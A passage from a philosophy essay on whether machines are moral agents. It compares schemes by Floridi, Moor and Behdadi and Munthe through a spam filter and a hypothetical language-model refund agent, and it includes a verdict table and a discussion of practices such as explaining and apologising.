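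His list has a weakness too. He accepts that a model may make up its reasons after the decision, and he is willing to judge those reasons by whether they would justify it. But reasons that played no part in the decision are poor evidence of what the model will do next time. For example, a bus might give an excellent explanation for braking when it actually braked because of a shadow on the road.

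### A spam filter and a refund agent

Two cases show how much the choice of scheme matters. One is the email filter that learns from its users and revises its rules overnight. The other is a customer service agent built on a language model, of a kind companies can now use. Suppose it reads complaints for an online shop, looks up orders, and pays refunds of up to £200 without staff approval. A timer starts it each morning, and it keeps notes on each customer that affect its later replies. In January, a customer writes that her heater broke the day after the refund period ended and that she has a newborn at home. The agent can refuse the refund, pay it, or pass her message to a member of staff.

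The table gives the likely verdict on each system. It also includes the standard view and the profile that Dung proposes instead of a single bar for agency.

| Scheme | Spam filter | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard view | Not a moral agent | Not a moral agent, unless it has the required mental states and freedom |
| Mindless morality | Moral agent, at a level that hides its code | Moral agent, if its notes count as a lasting change in how it responds |
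| Four kinds of ethical agent | Implicit ethical agent | Possibly an explicit ethical agent |
| Operational and functional morality | Operational, because its designers decided what counts as an error | Functional, if it can recognise why this case is unusual |
| Structural ethics | Moral factor | Moral factor, and a quasi-moral agent if it can deliberate about right and wrong |
| Agency profile | Little planning, and direct effects only on the mailbox | More planning and wider effects; whether it acts for reasons is in dispute |
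| Ten criteria for language models | Not designed for systems of this kind | Simulates moral agency; needs testing on each criterion |

Most of the schemes treat the two systems differently, or at least allow for a difference, because the refund agent may be able to take the baby into account, while the filter cannot consider anything like that. Mindless morality puts both in the same class, and the refund agent meets its criteria less easily than the filter does.

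This is a better criticism of the low bar than any complaint about how many things qualify as moral agents. The shop's manager needs to know whether she can explain to the agent that families with babies should get some leeway, or whether she has to rewrite its rules. She also needs to know whether its polite message about company policy has anything to do with why it refused. Floridi's criteria don't answer either question. They were never meant to, and he could add a finer classification, for example by accepting all of Moor's distinctions among the things he counts as moral agents. But the manager's answers would then come mostly from the finer classification.

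In 2009, Moor thought that sophisticated explicit ethical agents existed only in science fiction. A language model can now list the considerations for and against a refund, so the verdict in the table is a real possibility. It is only a possibility because Moor requires such an agent to act *from* ethical principles, not merely in accordance with them. He would test this by asking the machine to justify its decisions, but that test is less convincing now that a machine can produce a fluent justification for something it did for other reasons.

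### Practices instead of agents

Behdadi and Munthe would prefer to stop classifying machines as moral agents or not. They doubt that everyone in the debate is discussing the same concept. Some writers hold that only moral agents can be morally responsible, others that only responsible beings can be moral agents, and others that a machine could be responsible without being a moral agent at all. Many have invented their own terms, such as "quasi-responsibility", "surrogate agency" and "virtual" moral agency. Behdadi and Munthe suspect that many of these positions conflict much less than their defenders think.

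The dosing program supports their suspicion, since Johnson and Floridi could agree on all the facts about it and disagree only about whether it did evil. Their disagreement is not entirely verbal, because the patient's family may want to know whether someone wronged him or he died in an accident. But neither philosopher thinks the program owes the family anything, so the practical difference is small even here.

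Behdadi and Munthe propose asking instead how far machines should take part in human practices that normally involve moral agency and responsibility. They say we could discuss this without using the term "moral agent". They mention Sven Nyholm's idea that machines working with people might share agency and responsibility with them, and John Sullins's comparison of machines with dogs that people breed and train for particular tasks. They think children, whom we treat as more responsible as they grow up, may be a better comparison for machines that learn a great deal.

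One practice is giving somebody the final say. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, whose critique *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* answers, distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Their example is Corti, a system that warns emergency operators that a caller may be having a heart attack. A life is at stake, but the operator decides what to do. We don't need to ask whether Corti is a moral agent to ask whether it should ever make that decision itself. Moor adds that competence doesn't settle whether a machine should decide. A robot might choose a healthier dinner for someone than she would, but she could still reasonably insist on choosing for herself.

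This approach removes much of the trivialisation objection. If there is no single class of moral agents, the class can't be too large. There is also no single status that could mean too little, because the refund agent might take part in some practices and not others. The charge of redundancy fails too, because nobody would be using the term.

But a similar worry arises for particular practices, such as apologizing. Suppose the refund agent writes to the customer that it is truly sorry about her heater. When shop assistants say this, admitting the mistake is usually uncomfortable for them, and they may be more careful next time. The agent can send ten thousand such messages a day without anyone feeling uncomfortable. If customers come to expect this, an apology from a shop may soon mean nothing, even when a person writes it. This is more serious than making a word trivial, because people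 rely on apologies and can't just pick another term.

Behdadi and Munthe also favour a precautionary approach, on which it is better to wrongly treat something as a moral agent than to exclude a real one. Such caution makes good sense for moral patients, since a being that can suffer may be badly hurt if we wrongly exclude it, but it makes less sense for moral agents. If we wrongly exclude an agent, we fail to give it credit or hold it responsible, which may be unfair to it. If we wrongly include a machine, customers get empty apologies and the people who deployed it may find it easier to avoid blame. The two errors are much closer in harm than they are for patients, and it would be hard to name any harm in excluding the spam filter.

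We still need to know what each practice requires before we can decide which ones a machine should join. Keeping to a dose limit requires only reliable behaviour. Explaining a decision requires giving the reasons that actually led to it. Apologising seems to require being able to regret something. Behdadi and Munthe expect any such requirement to sometimes exclude people we want to include, or include machines we don't, and they call this the demarcation problem. For example, a rule that only those who can explain themselves may make promises would exclude some people with brain injuries and might let in the refund agent.

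The old disagreement about minds therefore returns as several smaller questions, some of which are easier to settle. Engineers can test whether a program keeps to a limit. It is harder to test whether the reasons a model gives affect what it does, but they can change the facts it cites and check whether its decision changes. If the shop's agent mentions the newborn baby in its reply, they can delete the mention of the baby from the customer's message and see whether she still gets her refund.
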